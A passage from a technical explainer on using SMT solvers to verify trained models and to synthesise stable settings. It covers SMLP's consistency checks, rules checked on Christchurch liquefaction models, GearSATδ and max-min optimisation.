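Suppose the engineer fixes the knob of the two-neuron network at p = 0.5, while another line of the specification requires p ≥ 1. No legal case then exists. If the engineer asserts y ≥ 100, the solver searches for a legal case with y < 100, finds none and returns unsat, so the assertion passes. The opposite assertion, y < 100, would also pass. Both are *vacuously* true, because any statement about all members of an empty set is true.

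Such contradictions can be hard to notice. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes one from a project that translates mathematics into a form computers can check. Two assumptions in a theorem about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals, two functions from optics, contradicted each other, yet a translation back into ordinary mathematics looked faithful. The project now checks for this by replacing a theorem's conclusion with a meaningless symbol and testing whether the proof still works. If it does, the proof didn't depend on the conclusion, most likely because the assumptions contradict each other.

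The equivalent check with a solver is to leave out the negated assertion and test whether the remaining constraints have a solution. SMLP does this before every task. Its specification file separates the constraints on knobs, η, from further assumptions about inputs and knobs, α. The manual by Brauße and colleagues describes four checks for verification, each of which requires a formula to be satisfiable (sat). In these formulas, p* is the chosen knob setting.

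| Check | Formula | What it means if the formula is unsat |
|---|---|---|
| Interface consistency | α and η | The assumptions contradict each other |
| Model consistency | α and η and φ_M | The model's formula contradicts the assumptions |
| Configuration consistency | p = p* and α and η and φ_M | The chosen setting is illegal |
| Assertion feasibility | p = p* and α and η and φ_M and P | The assertion fails in every legal case |

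A trained model returns an output for every input, so if the first check passes and the second fails, the encoding is probably wrong. SMLP reports ERROR if any of the first three checks fails. Otherwise it reports PASS or FAIL for the assertion, or UNKNOWN if the run ends too early.

The manual's example checks four assertions on a polynomial model with one input and two knobs. The first, y₂ ≤ 90, passes. The second gets an ERROR because its setting puts a knob at 3, which is not an allowed value. The third, y₁ ≥ −10, fails with a counterexample in which y₁ is about −58.4. The fourth, y₁ > 20, fails with the same counterexample, but SMLP also reports that no legal case satisfies it. Such a result often means that someone wrote the assertion or a constraint incorrectly. Problems at Intel have around 5 to 20 inputs and knobs, with ranges, grids and extra constraints, so these mistakes are easy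 to make. SMLP can also let the knobs deviate slightly from their setting during verification.

An assertion can pass all four checks vacuously if no legal case meets its premise. Suppose the rule is "if the groundwater is deeper than 5 m, the model does not predict sliding", but the declared range of depths ends at 5 m. The assumptions are consistent and the rule is true in every legal case, so it is feasible and passes. To rule this out, the engineer can first query for a case that meets the premise, or move the premise into α, where the consistency checks cover it.

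### Four rules for sliding ground

Kumar used a solver to check the earthquake models from the previous section. Of the 7,291 Christchurch sites, 42% slid, meaning that remote sensing showed more than 0.3 m of movement. An earlier boosted-tree model of the same data was right about 84% of the time, but in some regions it predicted less sliding when the shaking got stronger. Kumar wanted to know whether trained models obey basic expectations everywhere, such as that stronger shaking should not reduce the predicted sliding.

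The domain runs from 0.37 to 6.05 m for the groundwater depth g, from 0 to 3.29 km for the distance ℓ to the nearest free face, from 0 to 10.5% for the slope s and from 0.33 to 0.57 times the Earth's gravity for the peak ground acceleration a. It includes all but two of the sites. A model predicts sliding when its output f is positive. Kumar wrote down four specifications for every point in this domain:

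- **A (water table):** if g > 5, then f ≤ 0.
- **B (shaking):** if a₁ ≤ a₂, then f(g, ℓ, s, a₁) ≤ f(g, ℓ, s, a₂).
- **C (distance):** if ℓ > 2.5 and a < 0.35, then f ≤ 0.
- **D (flat ground):** if s < 0.1 and ℓ > 2.5 and a < 0.35, then f ≤ 0.

Rule B follows from soil mechanics. Kumar chose the thresholds in the other rules for Christchurch, and engineers elsewhere would need different ones. Earlier research found that the surface effects of liquefaction become negligible when groundwater is deeper than 3 to 4 m, so the 5 m threshold is cautious. The 2.5 km distance exceeds the largest recorded extent of sliding in Christchurch, and the weakest shaking at a site that slid was 0.37. Rule D is a weaker version of C, so any model that obeys C also obeys D. Checking D shows whether a model that breaks C does so even on flat ground. Only four sites in the data meet the premise of C, and only one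 meets the premise of D, so the models had almost no data to learn from in these regions.

Rules A, C and D only forbid predictions of sliding. A model that never predicts sliding would obey all four rules and still be right at 58% of the sites, so compliance alone does not show that a model predicts well. *Vancomycert*, for instance, proves that its network meets its specification but does not evaluate how well the network predicts.

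The five models Kumar checked in detail are two boosted trees and three EBMs, which are built from lookup tables. A model is *monotone* if its training software forces the output to move in only one direction as a chosen variable increases.

| Model | Accuracy | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, unconstrained | 82.5% | broken | broken | broken | broken |
| Boosted trees, monotone in g, ℓ and a | 69.3% | broken | proved | broken | broken |
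| EBM, unconstrained | 80.1% | broken | broken | broken | broken |
| EBM, monotone in a | 70.5% | broken | proved | broken | broken |
| EBM, monotone in all four variables | 67.2% | broken | proved | proved | proved |

For the unconstrained boosted trees, the solver found each counterexample within a second. The counterexample to rule A is a site with groundwater at 5.001 m, 1.35 km from a free face, with a slope of 1.58% and an acceleration of 0.37. The model predicts a 52% probability of sliding there. The counterexample to rule C is 2.501 km from a free face, with a slope of 0.05%, an acceleration of 0.33 and a predicted probability of 54%. Its slope is below 0.1%, so it also breaks rule D. Checking the EBMs took longer because their formulas are much larger. The check of rule C on the unconstrained EBM needed a solver specialised in linear real arithmetic and ran for 1,331 seconds.

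A solver returns any counterexample, not necessarily the worst, so the violations may be larger than these counterexamples suggest, all of which lie just past a threshold. The unconstrained boosted trees, for example, also predict sliding with 91% probability at a site where the groundwater is 5.65 m deep. The fully constrained EBM, which Kumar describes as breaking rule A by a thin margin, may also break it by more than its counterexample shows. In that counterexample, g is 5.003 m, s is 2.5%, a is 0.46 and the predicted probability is 50.3%. This model's prediction never falls as slope or shaking increases, so at the same depth and distance, with the steepest slope and strongest shaking in the domain, it is at least as high and may be much higher.

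The verdicts also differ in how much they depend on the chosen thresholds. The unconstrained boosted trees broke rule A at all seven thresholds Kumar tried between 3 and 6 m. Kumar reports that the same model's violations of rule C lie in a strip between 2.500 and 2.505 km from the free face, on slopes below 0.05%. If so, a limit of 2.51 km would have changed the verdicts on both C and D from broken to proved for this model. The unconstrained EBM breaks rule D even at 2.72 km, so a small change to the limit wouldn't change its verdict.

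Kumar used the narrow strip to compare the solver with sampling. A grid with 200 values for each variable has 1.6 billion points, of which 32.6 million meet the premise of rule C. Evaluating the grid took 184 seconds and revealed no violation, while the solver found one in 0.19 seconds. The grid was a weak test of sampling, though, because its distance values are about 17 m apart and the strip is 5 m wide. If the strip covers all groundwater depths and all accelerations below 0.35, it fills about 1/33,000 of the region where the rule applies, and a million random points from that region would almost certainly have hit it. The solver's real advantage is with the fully constrained EBM, where it proved rule C, which no number of samples could have done.

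### Monotonicity needs two copies of the model

No single site can break rule B. A counterexample is a pair of sites that are identical except for the shaking, so the formula has to contain the model twice:

φ_M(g, ℓ, s, a₁, y₁) and φ_M(g, ℓ, s, a₂, y₂) and a₁ ≤ a₂ and y₁ > y₂

For the unconstrained boosted trees, the solver quickly found such a pair, in which raising the acceleration from 0.42 to 0.52 lowers the output by 0.15. The solver took 480 seconds to prove that no such pair exists for the monotone boosted trees. It can refute the rule with one suitable combination of leaves from the two copies, but it has to exclude every such combination to prove the rule.

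Kumar found a much faster way, which is to run a small check on each tree separately. The model's output is a constant plus the outputs of its 100 trees, so if no tree's output ever falls as shaking increases, the model's output can't fall either. Like the 5-minute bounds in the example of the stages, these checks replace a huge number of combinations with simple facts about the parts. They took 0.6 seconds in total, and all 100 trees passed. This was expected, since the training software enforces monotonicity while it builds each tree, but the checks confirm that the enforcement worked.

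The per-tree test is *sufficient* but not *necessary*: passing it proves the rule, but failing it doesn't refute the rule. Take a model with two small trees:

h₁ = If(a < 0.42, 0, 0.5)

h₂ = If(a < 0.42, 0.2, 0)

As the acceleration passes 0.42, the second tree falls from 0.2 to 0, but the sum rises from 0.2 to 0.5. The model as a whole is monotone even though one tree fails the test. In such cases the engineer has to go back to the formula with two copies.

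This matters for one entry in the table of results. Kumar checked rule B on the EBMs by inspecting their lookup tables one by one, and counted the unconstrained EBM as breaking it because its table for shaking has 272 segments that run the wrong way. Failing this sufficient test doesn't prove that the model breaks the rule, because the tables for pairs of variables could make up for the dips. However, Kumar's plot of the complete EBM's prediction for one soil profile confirms the violation, because the prediction falls in places as the shaking increases.

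Outside geology, regulators demand monotonicity in credit scoring, insurance pricing and parts of clinical decision support, as *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) notes, because a risk score must not fall when a risk factor rises. The paper also proves that checking a trained network for monotonicity is as hard as certifying its robustness, the most widely studied task in neural-network verification, so engineers can use the same solvers for both. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) shows how to merge the two copies of the network into one larger network, and classifies the problem as co-NP-complete, so a counterexample is easy to confirm, but no known method proves monotonicity quickly for every network.

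Neural networks have no equivalent of the per-tree shortcut, because each layer feeds the next and the output is not a sum of separate small models. One alternative is to check slopes, since a ReLU network is monotone in a variable if its slope in that variable never has the wrong sign. *Monotonicity Under Federated Aggregation* (2026) expressed this condition as a mixed-integer program, which is closely related to an SMT formula, for networks with two hidden layers of 32 to 64 neurons. In preliminary runs, the solver did not finish within 90 seconds per rule, even with only 80 two-way choices. Almost every neuron could be on either side of zero somewhere in the domain, so the neurons' ranges ruled out few cases. The researchers didn't try longer time limits, and instead relied on a search for counterexamples and on coarser bounds.

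### Checking, constraining and rechecking

Kumar recommends a cycle in which the engineer trains a model for accuracy alone, verifies the specifications, studies the counterexamples, applies a targeted fix and verifies again. For the EBM, the first fix made the model monotone in shaking, which repaired only rule B. The second made it monotone in all four variables, which repaired C and D. Rule A still failed after both fixes, because monotonicity controls the direction in which the output moves, not its level. A model whose output falls steadily with groundwater depth can still be above zero at 5 m if the river bank is close and the shaking is strong. Without verifying again, an engineer might have assumed that a fully monotone model obeys all the rules.

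Pulina and Tacchella repaired their robot-arm network by retraining it on counterexamples, but they had a simulator to supply the correct values. Nobody can simulate the Christchurch earthquake at an invented site as reliably, so constraints are the more practical fix here. Kumar also suggests limiting the output after training. For a rule as simple as A, a line of code that overrides the model whenever g > 5 would be enough. For neural networks, *SMiLE* (2025) automates the cycle during training. It either proves that the network has the required property or guarantees an upper bound on how badly the network can violate it.

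The fixes reduce accuracy. Kumar trained 33 variants: 24 boosted-tree models with different depths, numbers of trees and constraints, and nine EBMs. Accuracy was 74.0 to 84.2% without constraints and 67.2 to 70.5% with them. No variant was both more than 80% accurate and fully compliant. Compliance here covers only rule B, which Kumar tested on 120 sampled soil profiles by increasing the shaking step by step and checking for a drop. The solver's proofs cover only representative models. Because a single real drop violates the rule, the samples are enough to show that the unconstrained models break it, but they don't prove that the constrained models obey it. The accuracies also come from a single earthquake, so we can't tell from them whether the constrained models would do worse in the next one.

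If retraining costs too much, the engineer can keep the model and block the inputs that violate a required property. Sato and colleagues did this at Hitachi with a house-price model of 100 trees and seven inputs. The solver proved in about one second that the predicted price never reaches $10 million. Two other properties failed: that the predicted price always exceeds $50,000, and that it is at least $500,000 for any house with at least 7,000 square feet of living area.

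A filter has to block more than a single counterexample, because nearby inputs probably violate the property too. Sato and colleagues started with a box around the counterexample and extended it in one direction at a time, as long as the solver kept finding violations in the added part. They then searched for violations outside the box and repeated the process until none remained. For the living-area property, this took 822 solver calls and about 18 minutes. The final boxes are certain to contain every violating input, but they also contain harmless ones, which a filter built from them would reject. By cutting up the box, they reduced its volume to 74% of the original.

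### Explaining a prediction and checking a rule

Engineers often examine models with SHAP, a method that splits a single prediction into one contribution per variable. Kumar applied it to the site with groundwater at 5.65 m, where the unconstrained boosted trees predict sliding with 91% probability and so break rule A. The distance to the free face contributed +1.67 to the output, the shaking +0.61, the slope +0.52 and the groundwater depth −0.12. Groundwater depth makes the prediction unacceptable, but its contribution is the smallest in size, so an engineer reading the list sees a plausible explanation based on a nearby free face, strong shaking and a steep slope.

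SHAP correctly showed that the depth of the groundwater had little influence on the prediction, which is what is wrong with the model. Someone who already had this site and rule A would spot the violation without any attribution. The hard part is finding the site, and SHAP explains only the sites it is given. A plot of SHAP values for many sites did reveal the drop between accelerations of 0.42 and 0.52, so attributions can raise the suspicion that a model breaks a rule, but they can't show that it obeys one.

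The solver can also produce explanations of its own. Kumar describes a procedure that looks for a small set of variables whose values guarantee a prediction, whatever values the other variables take. It starts with all variables fixed and frees them one at a time. After each step, the solver searches for an input that changes the prediction. If it finds one, the procedure fixes the variable again. Otherwise, the variable stays free.

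In the two-tree example from the previous section, the model predicts sliding at g = 5.5, ℓ = 0.5 and a = 0.45, with an output of 0.25. The procedure can free the groundwater depth, the slope and the acceleration, because with ℓ = 0.5 the second tree contributes 0.2 and the first never contributes less than −0.1. If it also frees the distance, the output can drop to −0.4. Fixing the distance at 0.5 is therefore enough to guarantee the prediction. Unlike a SHAP value, this explanation is a proved assertion about the model.

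### Physical laws in a learned simulator

Baheri and Laguna Peralta (2026), in *Can We Formally Verify Neural PDE Surrogates?*, checked physical rules on neural networks that replace a slow simulation of how a substance drifts, spreads and decays around a ring. Each network takes the concentrations at 8, 16 or 32 points and predicts them at a later time. The networks are Fourier neural operators, which convert their input into waves, rescale the waves and convert them back. With a fixed grid and fixed weights, these steps are linear, so the only "or"s in the formula come from ReLU neurons. Six of the ten networks had no ReLU neurons, and the other four had one layer of them.

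The domain contains all inputs with concentrations between 0 and 5 in which neighbouring points don't differ too much. The first rule was that the average concentration must not increase by more than 0.05, since the substance can only decay. The second was that no predicted concentration may be negative if all the initial ones are at least 0.1. Z3 gave these answers:

| Networks | Average must not increase | No negative concentrations |
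|---|---|---|
| 6 linear | 6 counterexamples | 2 proofs, 4 counterexamples |
| 4 with ReLU | 4 counterexamples | 1 counterexample, 3 timeouts |

The two proofs took 0.1 and 2.3 seconds, and Baheri and Laguna Peralta know of no earlier formal proofs for a network of this type. The networks have only 85 to 117 parameters. Their hidden layers kept random weights and only the last layer was fitted to the data, so the many violations are weak evidence of how well a normally trained network would follow the physics.

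Baheri and Laguna Peralta also ran a gradient search, which starts from random inputs and changes them step by step to increase the violation. It found negative concentrations in all four ReLU networks, including the three on which Z3 ran out of time. For the rule about the average, Z3 found the largest violation in seven of the ten networks, mostly the linear ones. It therefore makes sense to start with a search that takes little compute and to call the solver if that search finds no violation.

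To handle larger networks, Baheri and Laguna Peralta also tried a simplified formula that replaces the wave part of the network with a constant. Z3 then proved the rule about negative concentrations for all eight larger networks, in at most 2.2 seconds each. But the simplified formula describes a different function, so these proofs don't apply to the real networks. Its counterexamples are also unreliable, since one of the four it produced for the rule about the average didn't violate the rule when run through the real network.

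## How are knob settings found that hold for every input and for small deviations?

If an engineer has to set the transmitter's knobs permanently at the factory, the solver must find a setting, as it does for a query, and prove that the setting works at every temperature, as it does for an assertion. The signal must also stay good despite small manufacturing deviations. For example, a wire with a specified thickness of 4.0 units may come out at 3.9 or 4.1.

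### The formula for a stable setting

In their paper on the SMLP tool, Brauße and colleagues express all of this in one formula. It is equivalent to the following, where the arrow means "if … then":

∃p [ η(p) and ∀p′ ∀x ∀y ( θ(p, p′) and φ_M(p′, x, y) and α(p′, x) → β(p′, x, y) ) ]

In words, there is a setting p, among those that η allows, such that the requirement β holds for every nearby setting p′ and every input x that meets the assumption α. The symbols have these roles:

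- p is the setting the engineer specifies.
- η(p) limits the choice of p, for example to a range, a grid or certain combinations of knobs.
- p′ is the setting the finished part really has.
- θ(p, p′) is true when p′ is close enough to p to count. All such p′ together form the *stability region* of p.
- φ_M(p′, x, y) is the model's formula, as before.
- α(p′, x) is the assumption about operating conditions.
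- β(p′, x, y) is the requirement.

A setting that satisfies the formula is a *stable setting*. In an example from the same paper, α is x₁ > x₂ + x₃, β is y₁ > 2x₁, and the stability region contains everything within 0.5 of p. The solver must find knob values that keep y₁ above 2x₁ whenever x₁ > x₂ + x₃, even if the knobs are off by up to 0.5.

The limits in η apply to p but not to p′. If a supplier sells resistors of 2, 4 and 7 ohms, the engineer must choose one of those values, but a 7-ohm resistor can still measure 7.1 ohms, and the formula covers that case. Similarly, in the verification example from the manual by Brauße and colleagues, discussed in the previous section, the chosen setting is 7 and 6, but the counterexample with y₁ at about −58.4 has its knobs at 7.5 and 6.125.

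The assumption α applies to p′, so the solver ignores every deviation that breaks it. SMLP treats the declared knob ranges as assumptions, so it also ignores deviations beyond them. This is right if the range ends at a physical limit. If it ends only where the training data stop, a setting at the edge is protected only against deviations that stay within the range.

An assumption that links inputs to knobs can cause a worse problem by leaving some settings with no legal input. Suppose the input x runs from 1 to 2, the knob p runs from 0 to 3, and α requires x ≤ p. With a radius of 0.1, the setting p = 0.5 has no legal input, so it satisfies the formula whatever β is. The first two consistency checks from the previous section miss this because other values of p have legal inputs. Verifying the returned setting afterwards catches it, because SMLP then checks that this setting has a legal input.

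### Stability regions

For a single knob, θ(p, p′) is usually |p − p′| ≤ r, where r is the *stability radius*. SMLP accepts an absolute radius, such as 0.2, or a relative one, such as 10% of the knob's value. A relative radius of 10% covers 3.6 to 4.4 around a setting of 4 but only 0 itself around a setting of 0, so a knob that may be zero needs an absolute radius.

With several knobs, each can deviate by its own radius, so the region is a box. The box includes its corners, where every knob is off by its full tolerance at once. Such combinations may be very rare, but the formula gives them the same weight as all others. The method also permits other shapes, as long as they contain p and a quantifier-free formula describes them.

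Brauße and colleagues use a small model with one knob and one input to show what the radius changes:

- y = 0 if p ≤ 0 and x ≤ 0
- y = x if x > 0
- y = p otherwise

Here p runs from −2 to 2, x runs from −1 to 1, and the requirement is y ≤ 0. No setting meets it for all inputs, because y equals x whenever x is positive. If the engineer can rule out positive inputs, only the first and third lines matter. Every p from −2 to 0 then gives y = 0 and meets the requirement, but p = 0 does so only with a radius of zero. With a radius of 0.01, the region includes p′ = 0.01, where y = 0.01. The requirement fails in the same way for any positive radius. The setting p = −0.5 is stable for every radius up to 0.5.

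Without a stability requirement, p = 0 and p = −0.5 are equally good answers, and a solver may return either. Fragile answers like p = 0 are not unusual, because the simplex algorithm moves values to their bounds, so its solutions often lie on the edge of what the constraints permit.

### Why one solver call is not enough

The solver can prove that a fixed setting works by searching for a counterexample, which removes the "for all". This doesn't work on the whole formula because its negation, "for every p, some p′ and x make the requirement fail", still contains both quantifiers.

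A solver can also replace "for all x" with a list of particular values. If no single p works for every value on the list, then none works for every x, so the formula has no solution. However, a p that works at a thousand temperatures may still fail at another. The remaining option is to eliminate the quantifiers, which in the worst case takes a very large amount of computation, as Section 2 described for polynomial arithmetic.

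*Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) shows that deciding whether a formula about ReLU networks is true is NP-complete if the formula uses only "there exists". A proposed solution to such a formula is easy to check, because a program only has to evaluate the network on the given values and see whether the formula holds. A proposed knob setting is harder to check, since confirming it means proving that it works for all inputs and deviations, which is itself a co-NP-complete problem.

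Z3 and CVC4 could not solve the sample formula that Brauße and colleagues published with their Intel data. Going by its file name, the formula is for a receiver with channel 0 and byte 7, so even one of the sixteen combinations of channel and byte was too hard in this form. That was in 2020, and current solvers may do better.

### Candidates, counterexamples and exclusions

In their 2020 paper, Brauße and colleagues introduced a procedure called GearSATδ, which solves the formula through a series of quantifier-free calls. It works like this:

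1. **Candidate.** Search for a setting c that η allows, that lies outside all excluded regions, and that meets the requirement for at least one input. If there is none, stop with the answer "no".
2. **Counterexample.** Search the stability region of c for knob values d and a legal input at which the requirement fails. If there are none, return c.
3. **Exclusion.** Exclude every setting within r + δ of d, and go back to step 1.

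The third step excludes every setting within r of d, because each has the failure at d in its stability region and so cannot be stable. It also excludes a border around these settings whose width is the margin δ.

With a relative radius, the excluded settings extend further above a positive d than below it, because larger settings have larger regions. If the radius is 10% and the requirement fails at d = 1, the settings whose regions contain d run from 1/1.1 ≈ 0.909 to 1/0.9 ≈ 1.111.

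Here is a model with one knob and no inputs:

f(p) = max(10 − 20|p − 1|, 6 − |p − 4|, 0), with p from 0 to 6

It has a narrow spike of height 10 at p = 1 and a broad, gently sloping plateau that reaches 6 at p = 4. The engineer requires f ≥ 5 with a radius of 0.5, and the margin is 0.1. One possible run looks like this:

| Round | Candidate | f there | Stability region | Counterexample | f there | Newly excluded |
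|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 0.9 to 2.1 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 6 | 0.3 to 1.3 | 0.3 | 2.3 | 0 to 0.9 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 3.5 to 4.5 | none | | |

Two counterexamples exclude everything up to 2.1, including the whole spike. In the third round, the lowest value in the region is 5.5, at both ends, so the procedure returns p = 4. An optimiser that ignores deviations would return p = 1, where an error of 0.5 can reduce the output from 10 to 2.5. With a smaller radius of 0.25, however, the output around p = 1 never falls below 5, so the procedure would accept the first candidate.

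The published pseudocode for GearSATδ can miss real failures if it is implemented as printed. In both *Bayesian Optimisation with Formal Guarantees* (Brauße, Khasidashvili and Korovin, 2021) and the 2022 paper by Brauße and colleagues, the formula for the counterexample search includes the exclusions from earlier rounds, which should restrict only the candidates. Suppose the first candidate in the example is 3, and the solver refutes it with d = 2.5, which excludes 1.9 to 3.1. If the next candidate is 3.2, its stability region runs from 2.7 to 3.7, and the requirement fails between 2.7 and 3, where f is as low as 4.7. These failures all lie in the excluded zone, so the printed version would miss them and accept 3.2. The text of both papers correctly describes a search of the whole stability region, so the error is probably a slip in the notation.

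### What the answers guarantee

Brauße and colleagues report that they proved GearSATδ sound, terminating and δ-complete in the 2020 paper. *Soundness* means that any setting it returns is stable with the full radius r, because the last solver call has shown that the stability region contains no failure for any legal input. This doesn't depend on the margin, so the choice of δ can't make a returned setting wrong.

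The procedure *terminates* because each time it rejects a candidate, it excludes everything within δ of it. Each new candidate is therefore more than δ away from all earlier ones, and a bounded range can hold only finitely many such points. In the example, with a range of 6 and a margin of 0.1, there can be at most 60 candidates. The argument also assumes that each solver call ends, which holds for linear arithmetic.

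Without a margin, the search could go on forever, even in this example. The plateau reaches the threshold of 5 at p = 3, so the settings from 3.5 to 4.5 are stable. Suppose the solver proposes 3.3 and refutes it with a failure at 2.9, which excludes settings up to 3.4. It then proposes 3.45 and refutes it with a failure at 2.97, which excludes settings up to 3.47. It next proposes 3.48 and refutes it with a failure at 2.99. The candidates keep approaching 3.5 but never reach it, even though p = 4 is always available. With δ = 0.1, the first failure already excludes everything up to 3.5.

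*δ-completeness* guarantees that if the procedure answers "no", every setting allowed by η has a failure within r + δ. That failure may lie beyond r, so the procedure can miss a setting that is stable within r but not within r + δ.

This can happen in the example if the engineer raises the threshold to 5.45. The setting p = 4 is still stable, because the output in its region never falls below 5.5. Suppose the solver has excluded the spike as before and now proposes 3.9. It finds a failure at 3.4, where f is 5.4, and excludes 2.8 to 4.0. It then proposes 4.1, finds a failure at 4.6 and excludes 4.0 to 5.2. No candidates are left, so the solver wrongly answers "no". It would have accepted p = 4 if it had proposed that setting before 3.9.

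The procedure can't miss a setting that remains stable when the radius grows from r to r + δ, because no counterexample is close enough to exclude it. At a threshold of 5.4, for instance, p = 4 can't be excluded because it tolerates deviations of 0.6. An engineer who gets a surprising "no" can therefore repeat the run with a smaller margin δ. With δ = 0.01, the procedure is certain to find a stable setting for the threshold of 5.45 too, but it may take more rounds. The limit rises from 60 candidates to 600, and it rises much faster with several knobs.

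### Thousands of rounds on Intel's models

The 2020 evaluation of GearSATδ used ten data sets from Intel's work on signal quality, five from transmitters and five from the matching receivers. Brauße and colleagues call these data sets small but representative of how Intel models such devices.

The 2022 paper by Brauße and colleagues gives a detailed breakdown of the two days the solver-only procedure ran on each of Intel's six neural-network models without finishing. The procedure had to decide a series of thresholds to find the best stable setting with an accuracy of 0.05. The averages in this table are total times divided by the number of solutions found.

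| Model | Candidates found | Counterexamples found | Settings accepted | Seconds per candidate | Seconds per counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,376 | 1,375 | 1 | 40 | 40 |
| 1 | 3,254 | 3,253 | 1 | 25 | 9 |
| 2 | 1,025 | 1,023 | 2 | 30 | 82 |
| 3 | 2,608 | 2,608 | 0 | 27 | 16 |
| 4 | 1,112 | 1,110 | 1 | 7 | 97 |
| 5 | 1,446 | 1,446 | 0 | 29 | 49 |

A typical solver call took less than two minutes, and each proof that a setting was stable took only 19 to 44 seconds. The search took two days because nearly every candidate turned out to be unstable, so it needed many rounds.

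The size of the excluded boxes probably explains much of this. Suppose each knob runs from 0 to 1, with a radius of 0.05 and a margin of 0.01. One counterexample then excludes an interval of length 0.12, or 12% of one knob's range. With five knobs, the excluded box fills 0.12⁵, or about 0.0025%, of the space, so covering the whole space would take at least 40,000 boxes. The procedure only has to exclude settings that look good for at least one input, but an unstable area can still contain many of them.

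The candidate search also does not favour settings far from failures. It returns any point that reaches the threshold, including points just outside the last excluded box, where the next failure is often close by. Brauße and colleagues added Bayesian optimisation in 2022 because finding candidates and counterexamples with a solver can take a lot of computation. With Bayesian guesses for both, the search on model 1 finished after only 76 candidates.

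### Comparison with counterexample-guided synthesis

GearSATδ resembles a widely used method called *counterexample-guided inductive synthesis* (CEGIS). In CEGIS, one component proposes a solution, another searches for a case where it fails, and each failure narrows the choice of the next proposal. Pulina and Tacchella's retraining of the robot-arm network followed the same loop, but proposed new weights instead of new knob settings. Kong and colleagues also use CEGIS in their procedures for formulas with smooth functions.

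The usual form of CEGIS records the failing input, whereas GearSATδ records the failing knob values. The two-neuron model from the first section, y = 1 − |p − t| with p and t between 0 and 1, shows the effect of this difference. The engineer wants y ≥ 0.4 at every temperature t. Suppose the first proposal is p = 0, which fails at t = 1. CEGIS then requires all later proposals to work at t = 1, which rules out every p below 0.4. If the next proposal is p = 1, it fails at t = 0, and the same step rules out every p above 0.6, leaving exactly the settings that work at every temperature.

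GearSATδ, with a radius of 0.05 and a margin of 0.01, would find a failure near p = 0 in the first round and exclude at most the settings up to 0.11. It would need several more rounds if the solver kept proposing bad settings.

GearSATδ has the advantage of keeping its formulas small. CEGIS adds another copy of the model to the candidate search for each stored temperature at which p must work. For a network with 100 ReLU neurons, a thousand counterexamples would add up to 100,000 two-way choices. Each exclusion in GearSATδ adds only a few comparisons, such as "p < 0.9 or p > 2.1", and no neurons. Which method is faster depends on whether failures share a common cause, such as one extreme temperature, or are scattered across the knob settings.

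CEGIS can also handle deviations. With an absolute radius, p′ equals p plus an error e, and CEGIS can treat e as another input. But over real numbers, CEGIS can run forever, as GearSATδ can without its margin.

### SMLP's modes as cases of the formula

SMLP has separate modes for different questions, and the manual by Brauße and colleagues derives each from the formula above. The modes differ in which values the user supplies, which values the solver chooses and which condition replaces β.

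| Mode | User supplies | Solver chooses | Must hold for | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| certify | p and x | nothing | every p′ in the region | a query |
| query | nothing | p and x | every p′ in the region | a query |
| verify | p | nothing | every p′ in the region and every legal x | an assertion |
| synthesize | nothing | p | every p′ in the region and every legal x | β and all assertions |

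Two further modes add objectives to maximise. Certify and verify need only the counterexample search, because the user has already supplied the candidate. The formula for verify, for a fixed setting p*, is

θ(p*, p′) and φ_M(p′, x, y) and α(p′, x) and not P(p′, x, y),

where P is the assertion. If it is unsatisfiable, the assertion holds throughout the region. With a radius of zero, p′ has to equal p*, and the task becomes the ordinary verification of the previous section.

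A positive radius can require the solver to use polynomial instead of linear arithmetic. The polynomial y = 1 + 2p − p² + 0.5px is linear in x at p = 1, but if p′ can be anything from 0.9 to 1.1, it contains products of unknowns. ReLU networks and trees need only linear arithmetic either way, although a larger region can leave more cases to consider.

Query and synthesize are easy to confuse because both search for a setting. In the manual's model with y = 0, x or p, let x again run from −1 to 1 and the condition be y ≤ 0. A query with a radius of 0.5 succeeds, for example with p = −1 and x = −0.5, because the solver can choose a favourable input. Synthesis fails because every setting breaks the condition at positive inputs. An engineer who runs a query where synthesis is needed gets a setting that tolerates manufacturing errors but may work at only one temperature.

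Certify is useful when the candidate comes from elsewhere, such as an experienced designer or another optimiser. The manual's example tests four such cases. One passes, and one gives an error because a knob value is off the grid. Another fails because the query is false at the proposed values. The remaining case fails because the query, though true at the proposed values, is false somewhere else in the stability region.

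SMLP also reports this difference for queries, with separate entries for "feasible" and "stable". If a query is not feasible, no legal case meets the condition. If it is feasible but not stable, such cases exist but the search found none that tolerates the deviations, so a tighter manufacturing tolerance might be enough.

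## How is the best setting found, and how close to the optimum is it?

The search in the previous section needs a fixed requirement, such as an output of at least 5, but an engineer who wants the best setting doesn't know in advance how high a requirement the model can meet. SMLP therefore repeats the search with different thresholds until it has a close estimate of the highest one that a stable setting can reach.

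### The best worst case

In their 2022 paper, Brauße and colleagues define the goal precisely. Each setting p has a worst case, which is the lowest output f(p′) anywhere in its stability region. The best setting is the one with the highest worst case:

y* = max over p of [ min over all p′ in the stability region of p of f(p′) ]

They call this *max-min optimisation*, and y* is the *stable maximum*. If the model has inputs, the minimum also covers all their legal values. The definition assumes a continuous model and a closed, bounded domain, which guarantee that a best setting exists. A tree ensemble is discontinuous at its thresholds, but it has only finitely many possible outputs, so it also has a best setting.

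The spike-and-plateau model from the previous section, f(p) = max(10 − 20|p − 1|, 6 − |p − 4|, 0), has a plain maximum of 10 at p = 1. With a radius of 0.5, its stable maximum is 5.5, at p = 4. The best setting depends on the radius:

| Radius | Worst case around p = 1 | Worst case around p = 4 | Best setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 | p = 1 |
| 0.1 | 8 | 5.9 | p = 1 |
| 0.2 | 6 | 5.8 | p = 1 |
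| 0.3 | 4 | 5.7 | p = 4 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 5.5 | p = 4 |

As the radius shrinks, the stable maximum approaches the plain maximum. An engineer can use such a table to decide whether a tighter manufacturing tolerance is worth the cost. Reducing the radius from 0.3 to 0.2 would raise the guaranteed output only from 5.7 to 6, while reducing it further to 0.1 would raise the output to 8.

In their paper on the SMLP tool, Brauße and colleagues note that a variant of the definition could maximise the average output over the stability region rather than the worst-case output. That might suit a manufacturer who can accept discarding a few bad parts.

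### Binary search on the threshold

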